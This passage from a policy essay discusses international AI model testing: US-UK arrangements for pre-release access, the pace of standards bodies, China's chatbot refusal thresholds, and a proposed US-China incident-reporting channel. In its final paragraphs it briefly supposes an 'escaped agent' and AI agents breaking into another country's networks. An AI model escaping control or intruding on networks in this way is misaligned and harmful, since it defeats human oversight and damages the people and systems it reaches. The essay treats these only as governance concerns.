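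The request had some logic, since an unreleased model with strong hacking skills is a security risk and each additional tester is another place it could be stolen from. But the British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, so the US would have given up a lot of free testing by a close ally. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

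The reversal is encouraging for shared tests, but it also shows how fragile they are. British access depends on the goodwill of the companies and the White House, and it changed twice in about three weeks. The AI Office's legal right to evaluate models is more secure, but it doesn't cover unreleased models.

The administration's argument about losing time to China applies to mandatory testing before release if the tests take a long time. But shared tests might save time, since a developer could complete one evaluation that several governments accept instead of a separate one for each.

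The strongest objection is probably that international bodies are slow. The network carried out three joint tests in its first nine months and has published none since. ISO standards typically take about three years, by which time a test of AI agents could be useless. The best response is to limit formal standards to stable things, such as definitions and reporting formats, and leave the test tasks to the institutes, which can replace them every few months.

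Staying away also has a disadvantage. If the Paris signatories design the common format for evaluation results without CAISSI, American companies will probably have to use it anyway, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have already signed up.

### Where China matters

China does not belong to the testing network, but it is a full member of the ISO/IEC committee on AI, where each country has one vote. American and Chinese engineers on the committee can agree on what a term means or how to measure accuracy, but they are less likely to agree on what counts as harmful.

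China's rules illustrate the difficulty of agreeing on common benchmarks. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published requirements with the kind of numerical pass mark that the EU and NIST have avoided. A public chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. China was able to set these numbers, but the questions to be refused include political ones, and no European or American government would adopt that list.

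Testers can examine many Chinese models without Beijing's cooperation by downloading the weights, as the US centre did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But they need that cooperation for anything that happens before release, such as testing an unfinished model or learning about an escaped agent. A rule that requires such steps only outside China would largely fail to answer the administration's argument about competition.

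The United States and China seemed to be moving apart for much of the year. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing from July 2026, describes that trend. In September, however, AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping spent three days at the White House, and *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) presents those talks as a beginning. The two sides might find it easiest to start with incident reporting. Each would want a quick warning if the other's AI agents broke into its networks, and they could agree on a contact point and a short list of facts to report without settling what a chatbot may say about politics.
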